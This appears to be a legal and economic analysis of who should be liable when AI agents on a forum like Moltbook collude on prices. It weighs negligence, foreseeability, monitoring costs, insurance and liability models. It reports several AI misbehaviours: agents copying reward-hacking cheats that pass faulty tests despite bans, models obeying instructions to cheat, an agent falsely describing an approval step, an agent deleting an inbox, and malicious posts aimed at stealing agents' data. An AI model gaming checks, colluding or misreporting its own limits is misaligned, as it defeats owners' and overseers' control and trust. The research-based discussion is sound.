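*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of this, covering 30 prominent AI agents as of 31 December 2025, shortly before Moltbook opened. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, websites and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Only four companies made substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents, so a missing entry means they found no public information, and the company may still have the safeguard.

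Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions and visible reasoning. Another six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. For many of the business products, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual tasks.

Outsiders learned even less. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that people are told by default when they are dealing with AI. Seven agents had published, stable technical details that a website could use to recognise them, while six identified themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results.

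The index is almost a year old and leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally, but there is little sign that monitoring has caught up since. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), an opinion article with no new measurements, argued in July that regulators and developers now agree on the need for real-time monitoring, but that mature infrastructure to do it at scale does not yet exist. Even the ten agents with detailed records show a user only what her own agent did, which would not reveal the pattern in the ticket forum.

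### The costs of watching

Monitoring AI agents can cost about as much as running them, according to Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. It also takes people's time. An agent that reads 25 posts every 30 minutes will read 1,200 a day. At five seconds a post, its owner would need an hour and forty minutes every day to read them all.

She could ask for a summary instead, preferably from a separate program, since her agent might leave out the part that matters. Automatic warnings would help too, but Partnership on AI cautions that a badly adjusted system may overwhelm its users or miss serious failures.

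The harm to privacy may be greater. If people shop, bank and write letters through AI agents, a complete log of an agent's activity records much of its owner's private life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse such records, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a few companies. Logs can also leak, as Moltbook's database did, and a reseller's competitors could learn about her customers and costs from her agent's log.

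Chan and colleagues would therefore limit how many records someone can see and how much detail those records contain. A researcher might receive only statistics, while an investigator who showed a compelling need could see a named person's log. The CFTC already does something like this when it collects identifying information from traders who trade above a certain amount. A monitor for ticket sales could start with prices and times, and ask a court for the messages and names only if the prices moved together suspiciously. This would protect most resellers' privacy, but the monitor would miss a cartel that varied its prices enough to look competitive.

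### Whether it is safer not to look

The reseller could have read the forum but didn't. The law may treat her differently from someone whose AI agent joined a forum closed to humans, even though neither of them knew about the minimum price.

The reseller is in a weaker position in a negligence case, because her duty to supervise the agent may well have included checking the forum occasionally. The other owner could be at fault only for choosing a closed forum, and a court might be less willing to fault that choice, since businesses often have good reasons to keep conversations private.

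When liability depends on what a person actually knew, the two owners are in the same position, and both are better off than someone who looked and did nothing. *Eturas* protected travel agencies that had not known about the discount cap, but a reseller who reads about the minimum price loses that defence. She would then have to stop charging that price and lose money, so a lawyer concerned only with this rule might advise her not to read the forum.

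This advice would protect her only up to a point. Courts often treat someone who strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it as if they knew, a rule known as **wilful blindness**. But the rule does not cover an owner who suspects nothing because she has never thought about it. For her, the advice fails only if the court treats what her AI agent read as her own knowledge. In that case she gains nothing by staying away and has good reason to find out what the agent has read.

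Keeping logs creates a similar problem, because a complete log may be the best evidence against the person who kept it. An owner could therefore set her logs to be deleted every night. Yao's proposal that courts presume the worst about missing records would remove the advantage of deleting them, but only for people who had a duty to keep those records.

Hosts have reasons not to search for illegal content. A European host can search voluntarily without losing its protection from liability under the Digital Services Act, but it has to act on whatever it finds. A host with too few staff to act could decide not to search. An American host risks less by searching, because its protection under section 230 does not depend on what it knows.

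The most worrying incentive arises if owners are safest from liability where they cannot look. They would then have a reason to prefer closed forums, and hosts would have a reason to provide them. Courts could weaken this incentive by asking owners to justify choosing a forum they could not check. If the reseller read the forum every week but missed the minimum price, courts could still count her checks in her favour.

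## Could the principal have controlled or foreseen it?

Reading the forum every week would help the reseller only if she could have done something about what she found there. A court deciding whether she was careless would also ask what she should have expected before she sent her AI agent in. If a sensible instruction would have kept her agent out of the cartel, there is a strong argument that she should pay. If instructions have little effect once an AI agent starts reading what others write, there is a better argument for holding responsible the developer, who trained the model, and the host, who can change the rules for all forty agents at once. If nobody could have foreseen the minimum price, a negligence claim fails against everyone, so the buyers would need strict liability or something like the A-corp.

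Control and foresight do not always go together. Someone who releases a lit paper lantern cannot steer it, but can foresee that it may land on a roof and start a fire. They are to blame if it does, because they could have chosen not to release it. Likewise, a reseller who cannot influence what forty agents do together may be at fault for sending one of them if she should have foreseen the danger.

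### The kind of harm

In negligence, an injured person must show that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred, but not exactly how it would happen. The leading case is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. According to the legal study site Casebriefs, oil spilled into a harbour while the ship was taking on fuel, and drifted to a wharf. Two days later, during work on the wharf, hot metal landed on a floating rag and ignited the oil. The court held that the damage had to be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", as quoted by the Sydney firm Legal Helpdesk Lawyers. The company behind the ship did not have to pay for the fire, because a reasonable person could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn on water.

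The House of Lords applied the same idea in favour of the injured person in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. While two boys were playing there, a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The boy won because anyone could have expected a child to get burned by a lamp, even though nobody would have expected an explosion.

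Blycha and colleagues cite both cases to argue that an owner cannot defend herself by saying that AI agents are unpredictable, because that unpredictability is part of the risk she took. They apply the same reasoning to companies whose staff use AI agents without permission, which they believe now happens in most organisations. They argue that directors should know this happens, so directors cannot call the resulting harm unforeseeable merely because nobody told them.

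The argument depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Everyone knows that an AI agent may do something its owner did not want, but if that were enough, owners would in effect be strictly liable for almost anything. Nobody, however, could have foreseen that forty agents would settle on a particular price in a particular forum. *Hughes* suggests a description between these extremes, such as "burns" rather than "injury" or "an exploding lamp". For the ticket buyers, a fair description would be that sellers' software may coordinate prices if it can exchange price information.

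The reseller could have foreseen that more easily than most harms, since she sent her pricing software to swap tips with her competitors' software. An owner who sent an agent to discuss philosophy and later learned it had joined a price-fixing arrangement would have a much better defence.

### Judging control from the timing of posts

Some principals may have had more control than they admit. If the reseller had typed the instruction to post about the $80 seat, she could hardly blame the software. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how often people prompted the posts on Moltbook. An OpenClaw agent runs on a schedule by default, but a person may prompt it at any hour, so Li measured how regularly each agent posted.

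Suppose two agents each post six times in 20 hours. The gaps between the first agent's posts are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The second agent's gaps are 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 1 hour and 17 hours. The average gap is four hours for both agents. The standard deviation, which measures how far the gaps typically lie from their average, is about 0.6 hours for the first agent and 6.5 hours for the second. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the coefficient of variation, which is about 0.16 for the first agent and 1.6 for the second.

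Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Over 14 days, 9,838 agents posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. Li left out the 82% of accounts in the data that had posted fewer than five times.

Li also looked for the origins of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Claims of consciousness, a joke religion called Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all started with irregular accounts. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's own instruction file, so in that case the host had more influence than any owner.

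But timing is only a proxy for control. An agent that nobody touches can look human-influenced, because the heartbeat prompts it to visit the site but not necessarily to post. If it posts on a random fraction *p* of its visits, its coefficient of variation will be about √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits would score about 0.7, which Li treats as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. Moltbook also cut the recommended interval from four hours to 30 minutes in the middle of Li's 14 days, which would have made the timing of some untouched agents less regular.

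Mechanical timing can also hide a person's involvement. Li found that four accounts had produced about a third of the comments collected in the first part of the study, almost all on one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The comments probably came from a script that somebody had decided to run.

Li had no posts known to have been prompted by people, so the main check on the method comes from the security breach at the end of January. Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's key, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that owners who had been directing their agents came back first.

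This check is weaker than it looks because every owner had to reconnect. An early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not that the owner was telling the agent what to post. Li's account is also inconsistent. It gives the overall share of irregular accounts as 36.9% here but 54.8% elsewhere, and it says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the stated start and end are about 68 hours apart. Another passage even says that agents on a regular schedule resumed first.

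How regularly an agent posted was almost unrelated to two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording in its posts and the characteristics of its owner's X account. Li takes this to mean that the signals measure different things. That may be right, but it leaves the shutdown as the main evidence that irregular timing indicates human involvement.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, also used timing but got a very different result. They collected 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents between January and June. They counted 30,076 (79%) of the 38,199 agents that had been active long enough as running on a regular schedule. Their test included comments, excluded accounts with repeated long silences and gave little weight to a few unusually long gaps. If the second agent in the example kept up its pattern for several weeks,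 it would pass this test, although Li would call it human-influenced.

Neither 15% nor 79% is a reliable estimate of how many AI agents run by themselves. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) treats its results only as patterns on the site, since people may imitate agents or control several at once. A court would need the owner's records, such as the instructions she typed on the day of the post.

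### What owners decide and what they leave open

Even an owner who never prompts a post has usually shaped it in advance. The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, argues that the people who write an agent's configuration files determine what it believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. It calls the result "delegated agency". But the site's ranking system then affects what the agent reads, and other agents reply to what it writes. The firm concludes that instructions can spread and produce outcomes "that no single human directly controls". This is plausible, but the firm did not measure how often it happens.

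10a Labs measured what an agent is likely to encounter on Moltbook. It used a language model to sort 228,684 posts and classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labelled manipulative, a category the firm admits may be too broad. The figure for explicitly malicious posts, 1.48%, is firmer because a security specialist reviewed the posts the model had flagged. One malicious post offered free access to a Claude model through an unknown server, whose operator could have read whatever the agents sent.

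If the malicious posts were spread evenly, an agent that read 25 posts per visit would come across one about every three visits. An owner who gives an agent her passwords and sends it to Moltbook should therefore expect somebody to try to steal them.

Other agents may offer a little protection. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions drew more warnings than other posts. However, they identified instructions with a word list that included ordinary words such as "use" and "should", and they assumed that software had written everything. They also could not tell whether any agent had followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

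Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Of those surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds made changes at least once a week. Most had given the agent a persona or some of their own material. One man had started his agent on affordable food and added finance when he noticed that it kept responding to the same things. Another had set a strategy for promoting his business and left the wording to the agent. These owners controlled what their agents were for.

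Owners had less control over where a conversation went. Of the 50 who answered the question, 34 said other agents' reactions influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. An artist who had given his agent a few starting ideas said themes appeared that he had "never explicitly told it" about. Agents' posts also tended to become less varied over their first weeks on the site, so an owner who checks an agent in its first week cannot assume it will behave the same way in its fifth.

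One interview shows how easily an owner could be mistaken about her control if she relied on her agent's account of it. When the researchers asked participants to question their agents, one agent replied that it could not post replies on Moltbook without its owner's approval. The owner told the researchers that no such approval step existed and that the agent posted automatically every three hours. If the reseller had asked her agent whether it could agree on prices without her, its answer would have been poor evidence of what it could do.

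The owners in the study were probably more attentive than most. The researchers mainly looked for owners whose agents wrote unusual things, and only 53 of the 285 people they invited gave usable survey responses. All the interviewees were men, and most worked in technology. A small ticket business that installs an agent to save time is unlikely to revise the agent's instructions every week.

### Changing the settings

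*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* tested whether an owner's changes to an agent cause its later behaviour, which interviews cannot show. The study ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent kept the default settings, while the others each had a different personality file, model or set of operating rules.

The personality file made the most difference. One agent, told to speak rarely, wrote an average of 9 words at a time, while another, told to explain things, wrote 261. An agent told to be contrary used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. Changing the model affected length less, with averages between 92 and 216 words, and changing the rules affected it least.

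This is good evidence that an owner can shape how her agent writes, even in a busy forum full of strangers' software, but weaker evidence that she can limit where it posts. The researchers told two agents to check each action for accuracy and safety before taking it, yet one of them posted in 11 of Moltbook's communities, more than any other agent in the study. The researchers suspect this was because they had also erased its memory after every session, so it formed no habits. But they had only one agent for each setting, so the result could be chance.

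The experiment measured style, not harm. It did not test whether an agent would obey a ban when breaking it would help with the task, which the reseller would need to know.

### When one agent sees another cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to that question. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Vaid fixed the design and predictions for each experiment before running it.

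Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Each agent had instructions not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not finish. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed the test or reported the problem. Others cheated, for instance by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

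When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running on the same model, with the ban still in their instructions, into teams of 4 or 16. Each team had a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

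In those teams the agents produced the cheats themselves, so agents that saw one may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. Other experiments avoided this by planting the cheat. A single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for the model Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1.

The 44% seems to be largely the effect of one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Among agents that had seen no cheating, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not. The sentence accurately described the system, and few people would have guessed that it would encourage cheating. The reseller's request for "the best price" could have had a similar effect on her agent without her realising it.

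Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared file also cheated. Vaid suggests that a rejected cheat still gives other agents a method, though not the permission that an accepted one gives.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

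The cheating could be curbed. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share of cheating was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, so this does not prove that Anthropic's models are generally safer. Vaid also points to another study, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

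These experiments are more convincing evidence of what causes cheating to spread than anything from Moltbook, because Vaid could change one thing and keep the rest the same. But they are further from real life. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The experiments do not show how often an AI agent in a real forum would be the first to break a rule, or whether a price-fixing proposal would spread the same way.

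### Who could have changed the outcome

The two experimental studies seem to conflict on how much an owner's instructions matter. On Moltbook, an agent's personality file strongly affected its behaviour despite what other agents wrote. In Vaid's teams, one example from another agent was often enough to make an agent break an explicit ban. The results probably differ because obeying the ban kept the agents from passing the test, whereas a chatty style did not interfere with any goal. A rule against discussing prices is more like the ban, because obeying it makes the best price harder for the reseller's agent to get.

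To prove negligence, the reseller's customers must show that she was careless to leave out a line forbidding talk of prices, and that the line would probably have prevented their loss. She could use Vaid's results to argue that her agent would have copied the other agents even with that line. The customers could answer that 93% of the agents in the experiment obeyed the ban when they worked alone, and that every owner in the forum could have added the same line. If all forty had, there might have been no first offer to copy.

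A limit outside the model would be more reliable. One owner in the study by Lai and colleagues had apparently put his restrictions into ordinary program code, which blocked any draft that broke them. This account comes from his agent, so it needs the same caution as the claim about the approval step, but the technique is simple. The reseller could have let her agent read the forum but not post there, which would have stopped the message about the $80 seat. Or she could have had her shop reject any price change she had not approved, which would at least have given her a chance to notice that the price was rising.

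None of this would have controlled the other thirty-nine agents. The developer and the host were best placed to influence those. If developers can train a model that reports a faulty test 84 times out of 84, they will find it harder to argue that copying other agents is unavoidable. A host can decide what the agents see and post a warning to all of them at once, before anybody has agreed to anything. Each reseller chose to take part and could have withdrawn, but no single reseller could do much to change what the group did.

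### What people should expect now

A court judges foresight by what a reasonable person should have known at the time, so the answer depends partly on the date. When Moltbook opened in January 2026, an owner could plausibly say that nobody knew how thousands of strangers' AI agents would behave together. By December, researchers had published studies of malicious posts on the site and of rule-breaking that spread between agents. The attack on the Matplotlib maintainer had also been widely discussed. An owner who now lets an AI agent publish a blog without review would struggle to argue that the agent's personal attack on a stranger was unforeseeable.

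Published research makes a failure easier to foresee for some people than for others. A company that develops AI agents should follow the research on how they fail, and so should a host that invites thousands of them to its site. Few people would expect a small ticket seller to have read a paper on programming tests that appeared in late November. She might learn of the danger through the news, a trade association or a warning when she installs the software. If the developer knew and did not tell her, that is a reason to shift some of her blame to the developer.

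The new findings also have to concern the kind of harm that occurred. Vaid's work makes it easier to foresee that an AI agent will break a rule after seeing another do so, but it doesn't directly address overcharging customers. The older evidence on pricing software is more useful for that harm, including the higher margins at German petrol stations whose algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Anyone who knew about those stations had reason to worry about letting pricing software communicate.

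So the reseller's best defence is probably that she could not control the group, rather than that she could not have foreseen the harm. That would be a good defence if her customers blamed her for failing to restrain her competitors' agents. It would be much weaker if they blamed her for sending her own agent there with so few limits, because she alone made that choice and could have reversed it at any time.

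## Which liability rule would lead people to take more care?

A judgment against the reseller would repay her customers, and it might also lead some other ticket sellers to write stricter instructions or start reading their logs. Economists who study liability judge a rule mainly by this effect on later behaviour. They would usually make whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply pay for it, because that person then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

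Courts similarly weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm when they decide whether someone was careless. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a responsible company director could not approve an AI agent unless its authority was limited and could be withdrawn.

### Care, activity and ability to pay

Liability can affect how much people do a risky activity, as well as how carefully they do it. A driver can avoid accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less, but a negligence claim usually concerns only how carefully she drove. A reseller who takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing in negligence, even if the forum is of little use to her. Under strict liability she would pay for any harm she still caused, so she would have to consider whether using the forum was worth it.

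A liability rule also has little effect on people who cannot pay. Someone with $2,000 can lose only $2,000, whether the judgment is for $5,000 or $200,000. This is one economic argument for making employers pay for their employees' torts. An employee who could never pay for an accident has too little reason to avoid one, while the employer usually has more money and can choose, train and supervise the employee. An AI agent owns nothing, so the case for making somebody else pay is even stronger. But this doesn't settle whether the principal, the developer or the host should pay.

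### Forty reviews or one monitor

Suppose the forty agents have a 10% chance each year of settling on a minimum price, which would cost the buyers $200,000. The expected loss is 10% of $200,000, or $20,000 a year. If all forty resellers review their agents' logs, the chance falls to 6% and the expected loss to $12,000. The reviews reduce the expected loss by $8,000 a year, or $200 per reseller if each reseller's review helps equally.

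If a review costs $100, the reviews are worth doing, because the resellers spend $4,000 in total and save $8,000. But most of the $200 each review saves goes to other people. If every reseller repays only her own customers, she bears one-fortieth of the loss, so her review lowers her expected bill by $5. If the buyers can trace only ten resellers, and those ten share the whole loss, each of them saves $20 by doing a review. The other thirty save nothing, because nobody can make them pay.

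If a reseller's liability does not depend on how careful she was, she will review her log only if she expects to owe the full $200,000 herself. The review is then worth the full $200 to her. To give all forty resellers this incentive, each would have to owe the full amount. That comes to $8 million for a loss of $200,000, and the state would have to collect most of it as fines. Even then, a reseller with less than $100,000 would not review her log. One review lowers the chance of a judgment by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she would be spending $100 to protect less than $100.

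Negligence could work better, because a reseller who reviews her log might escape liability altogether. Suppose a court made every reseller who skipped the review repay her own customers. Reviewing would then save her $500 a year if no other reseller did it, and $305 if all the others did. But her customers would normally have to prove that her review would probably have prevented their loss. One review lowers the chance of the cartel from 10% to 9.9%, so it would prevent only about one cartel in a hundred. Their claim would fail, and she would have no financial reason to review her log. A court could avoid this result only by relaxing the rules on causation.

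The host can do better by monitoring the whole forum for $6,000 a year, which would cut the chance of a cartel to 2% and the expected loss by $16,000. A host that had to pay for the whole loss would do this. The remaining expected loss would be $4,000. Forty reviews at $100 each would cost the same amount, so they could at best break even.

### When a different rule does better

The costs here are invented, and different costs could make a different rule best. Each amount below is what people spend on precautions plus the expected loss, so lower is better. The amounts are for a case where everyone who owes money can pay it.

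| Rule | Review $100, monitoring $6,000 | Review $300, monitoring $6,000 | Review $100, monitoring $18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reseller repays her own customers | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Ten traceable resellers share the whole loss | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Each reseller faces the full loss | $16,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Each reseller who skips the review repays her own customers | $16,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 |
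| The host pays the whole loss | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

At $300, the reviews are not worth doing, because they cost $12,000 and save $8,000. A court that still expected them would make matters worse, because resellers would do them to avoid being sued. If monitoring costs $18,000, perhaps because the agents write in code, the host would rather pay for the harm than prevent it, and the resellers' reviews become the better precaution. If software cut the cost of a review to $4, even a reseller who repaid only her own customers would do one.

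The host must also have enough money at stake to make monitoring worthwhile. Monitoring lowers the chance of a judgment by eight percentage points, so a host with less than $75,000 to lose would save less than the $6,000 that monitoring costs. Splitting the loss can also remove the incentive to monitor. A host that bore half the loss would still monitor, because doing so would save it $8,000, but one that bore a quarter would save only $4,000 and would not.

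The law might get the host to monitor without making it liable. If every reseller had to repay her own customers, monitoring would save each reseller $400 a year. The host could cover its costs by charging them $150 each, and they would still be better off. But if the buyers could trace only ten resellers, those ten would save $4,000 in total, which is less than the monitoring costs. Resellers would also need to know how well each forum monitored its agents before they could choose a safer one.

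Whether the forum should exist may depend on who monitors it. Suppose its tips are worth $350 a year to the reseller. If everyone reviews their own logs, her customers still face an expected loss of $300 and her review costs $100, so her participation costs $50 more than it is worth. Strict liability would give her a reason to leave, but negligence would not. If the host monitors instead, her customers' expected loss is $100 and her share of the monitoring is $150, so her participation is worth more than it costs.

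These figures leave out the resellers' gains from the cartel. Repaying a $5,000 overcharge only cancels a reseller's gain, so a review would not save her even $5, and she would have no reason to pay for monitoring. The smaller sums apply to a harm such as a leaked customer list, from which she gains nothing. For price-fixing, fines or triple damages could give her a reason to take care. The host's incentive is more reliable here because it doesn't receive the overcharge.

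### Cheating through a machine

Guilt, as well as costs, affects how people act. Many would feel bad about lying to a customer but might feel less bad about profiting from a false statement that software generated.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people reported ten die rolls, either themselves or by instructing a simple program. Each report earned its number in cents, so people could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who had to specify which number the program should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. Among those who picked a set of examples to train it, about half did. Among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, 801 people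 could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in much the same way.

The dial let people profit from lies without telling the program to lie. The reseller's request for "the best price" is similarly vague, but she wrote it in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote their own instructions for the die game, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people to. The dial result may therefore overstate how much people would cheat through an AI agent like OpenClaw.

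Whether a person or an AI model received the instructions made a larger difference. Köbis and colleagues gave the same instructions to AI models and to people they paid to follow them. In the die game and a similar tax game, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. An explicit ban at the end of the instructions reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness.

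An employee may therefore refuse to carry out an employer's dishonest plan, while an AI agent will often comply. This strengthens the case for holding principals at least as responsible for their AI agents as for their employees. Developers also bear some responsibility, since they decide whether users can set a vague goal or have to be specific. But participants in the die game could earn at most 60 cents and faced no penalty for cheating. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the experiments did not test collusion.

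### Blaming the delegate

Delegation can also change how harshly other people judge someone. In the main experiment of *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the first two players and one each for the others. The first player could also leave the choice to the second, who would gain just as much from the unfair division. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

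First players who chose the unfair division themselves received an average punishment of 4.27 points. When they delegated and the second player chose it, their punishment averaged only 1.31 points, and the second player's averaged 3.96. The first players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible, compared with only 17% in a version without it. Delegating also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. When other students played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five.

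In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair division. When it did, the first player received 2.98 points of punishment, compared with 4.64 for making the unfair choice directly. So people could shift some blame even to a die, though much less than to another player. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that blame also shifts to a person who can choose only between two unfair outcomes.

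An AI agent writes like a person, as the second player would, but like the die it has nothing to lose. If judges and juries react as the students did, they may be too lenient with the reseller when they decide whether she was careless. Strict liability would reduce this danger because it does not require them to find fault. However, the students were dividing small sums, and a trial gives people more time and evidence.

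Delegating to software can make people more selfish, but *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them less selfish in a game about a risk shared by a group. Players in such a game protect themselves by cooperating. Ticket resellers can profit by cooperating against their customers, so the result gives little reason to expect that resellers who delegate will treat buyers better.

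### What insurance could change

Insurance could solve the problem of small shares. An insurer that covered all forty resellers' repayments to their customers would bear the whole $200,000, so each review would save it the full $200. It would have good reason to require reviews if they cost $100 but not if they cost $300. Paying the host to monitor the forum would be better still, because the cost of covering each reseller would fall from $500 a year to $250, including her share of the monitoring.

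But a reseller who pays a fixed premium saves nothing by being careful. Insurers normally deal with this by making customers bear part of each loss or by offering discounts for precautions. They need evidence of what the customer did and an estimate of how often losses will occur. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li thinks both are difficult to get because AI agents leave few records of their actions and can act differently in the same situation. In one of his examples, an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

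It may also be unclear which policy applies. James Li imagines a shared task on Moltbook in which one agent reveals its owner's current clients to another. The loss might fall under cyber insurance, insurance against professional mistakes, or both. An owner with only one of these policies could end up arguing with her insurer. She might have no cover for price-fixing, since many policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing and the insurer could argue that her agent's agreement to fix prices falls under that exclusion.

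Insurers also prefer losses that occur independently, as most house fires do. Forty agents using the same model in the same forum could produce forty claims at once, and a faulty update to the model could cause similar claims from other forums. Compulsory insurance would ensure that buyers received some money, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with immunity for companies that adopt safeguards such as outside audits, and with a no-fault scheme that would compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Immunity would encourage companies to adopt the safeguards but leave the buyers with the loss if the safeguards failed. A no-fault fund could pay the buyers even if nobody could trace any of the resellers. But if every reseller paid the same levy, none would save money by taking more care.

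### The liability models compared

The table shows how each model would work if a court or legislature adopted it. Several models could help the ticket buyers only if the law changed first.

| Model | Who pays | What the injured person must prove | If nobody can trace the agent | Who takes more care | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the principal | The careless principal | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable loss | The principal escapes | Principals whose own precautions clearly matter | One review rarely makes a provable difference |
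| Vicarious liability of the principal | The principal, even if careful | The agent did wrong within its assigned work | The principal escapes | Principals, if their share is large enough | A small share gives little reason to check |
| Liability of the developer | The developer | A defect or carelessness that caused the loss | The developer can still pay if the model is known | Developers, through training and default settings | Free models may have no solvent developer |
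| Liability of the host | The host | The host contributed to the harm or ignored a complaint | The host can still pay | Hosts, through monitoring and checks on owners | Agents can move to spaces without a host |
| Algorithmic corporation | The company, up to its assets | A wrongful act with the company's signature | A business that skipped the checks may pay | The AI agents, if losing money deters them | The company may have too few assets |
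| Joint and several liability | Any liable participant the buyers find | Usually an agreement or knowing participation | The other participants cover the missing share | Participants who are easy to find and can pay | A minor participant may face ruin |
| Proportionate liability | Each liable participant, for one share | Participation and a way to measure shares | The buyers lose the missing share | Almost nobody, if the group is large | The shares are too small to change behaviour |
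| No-fault fund | Everyone who pays the levy | A loss that an AI agent caused | The fund still pays | Almost nobody, unless careful people pay less | A flat levy does not reward care |

Under the first set of invented figures, making the host liable works best because one monitor can do more than forty reviewers can. That advantage disappears on an open network with no host, or where a host is liable only after a complaint.

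### Lawsuits or rules in advance

Most of these models depend on somebody suing. A buyer who overpaid $10 for a ticket will not hire a lawyer, and a reseller who knows this has less reason to take care. A government could instead set rules in advance, such as a duty on hosts to keep logs, and penalise anyone who broke them, even before any harm occurred. Such rules can also influence people who could never pay a large judgment. But officials have to know which precautions are worth the cost. A rule requiring log reviews would be sensible if the reviews cost $100 and wasteful if they cost $300, and resellers know the cost better than officials do.

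In October 2026 the White House favoured relying on lawsuits. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent had told Congress the month before that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

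On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It specified no penalty. A duty to report incidents is more like a rule set in advance than a lawsuit, since it applies whether or not a victim sues.

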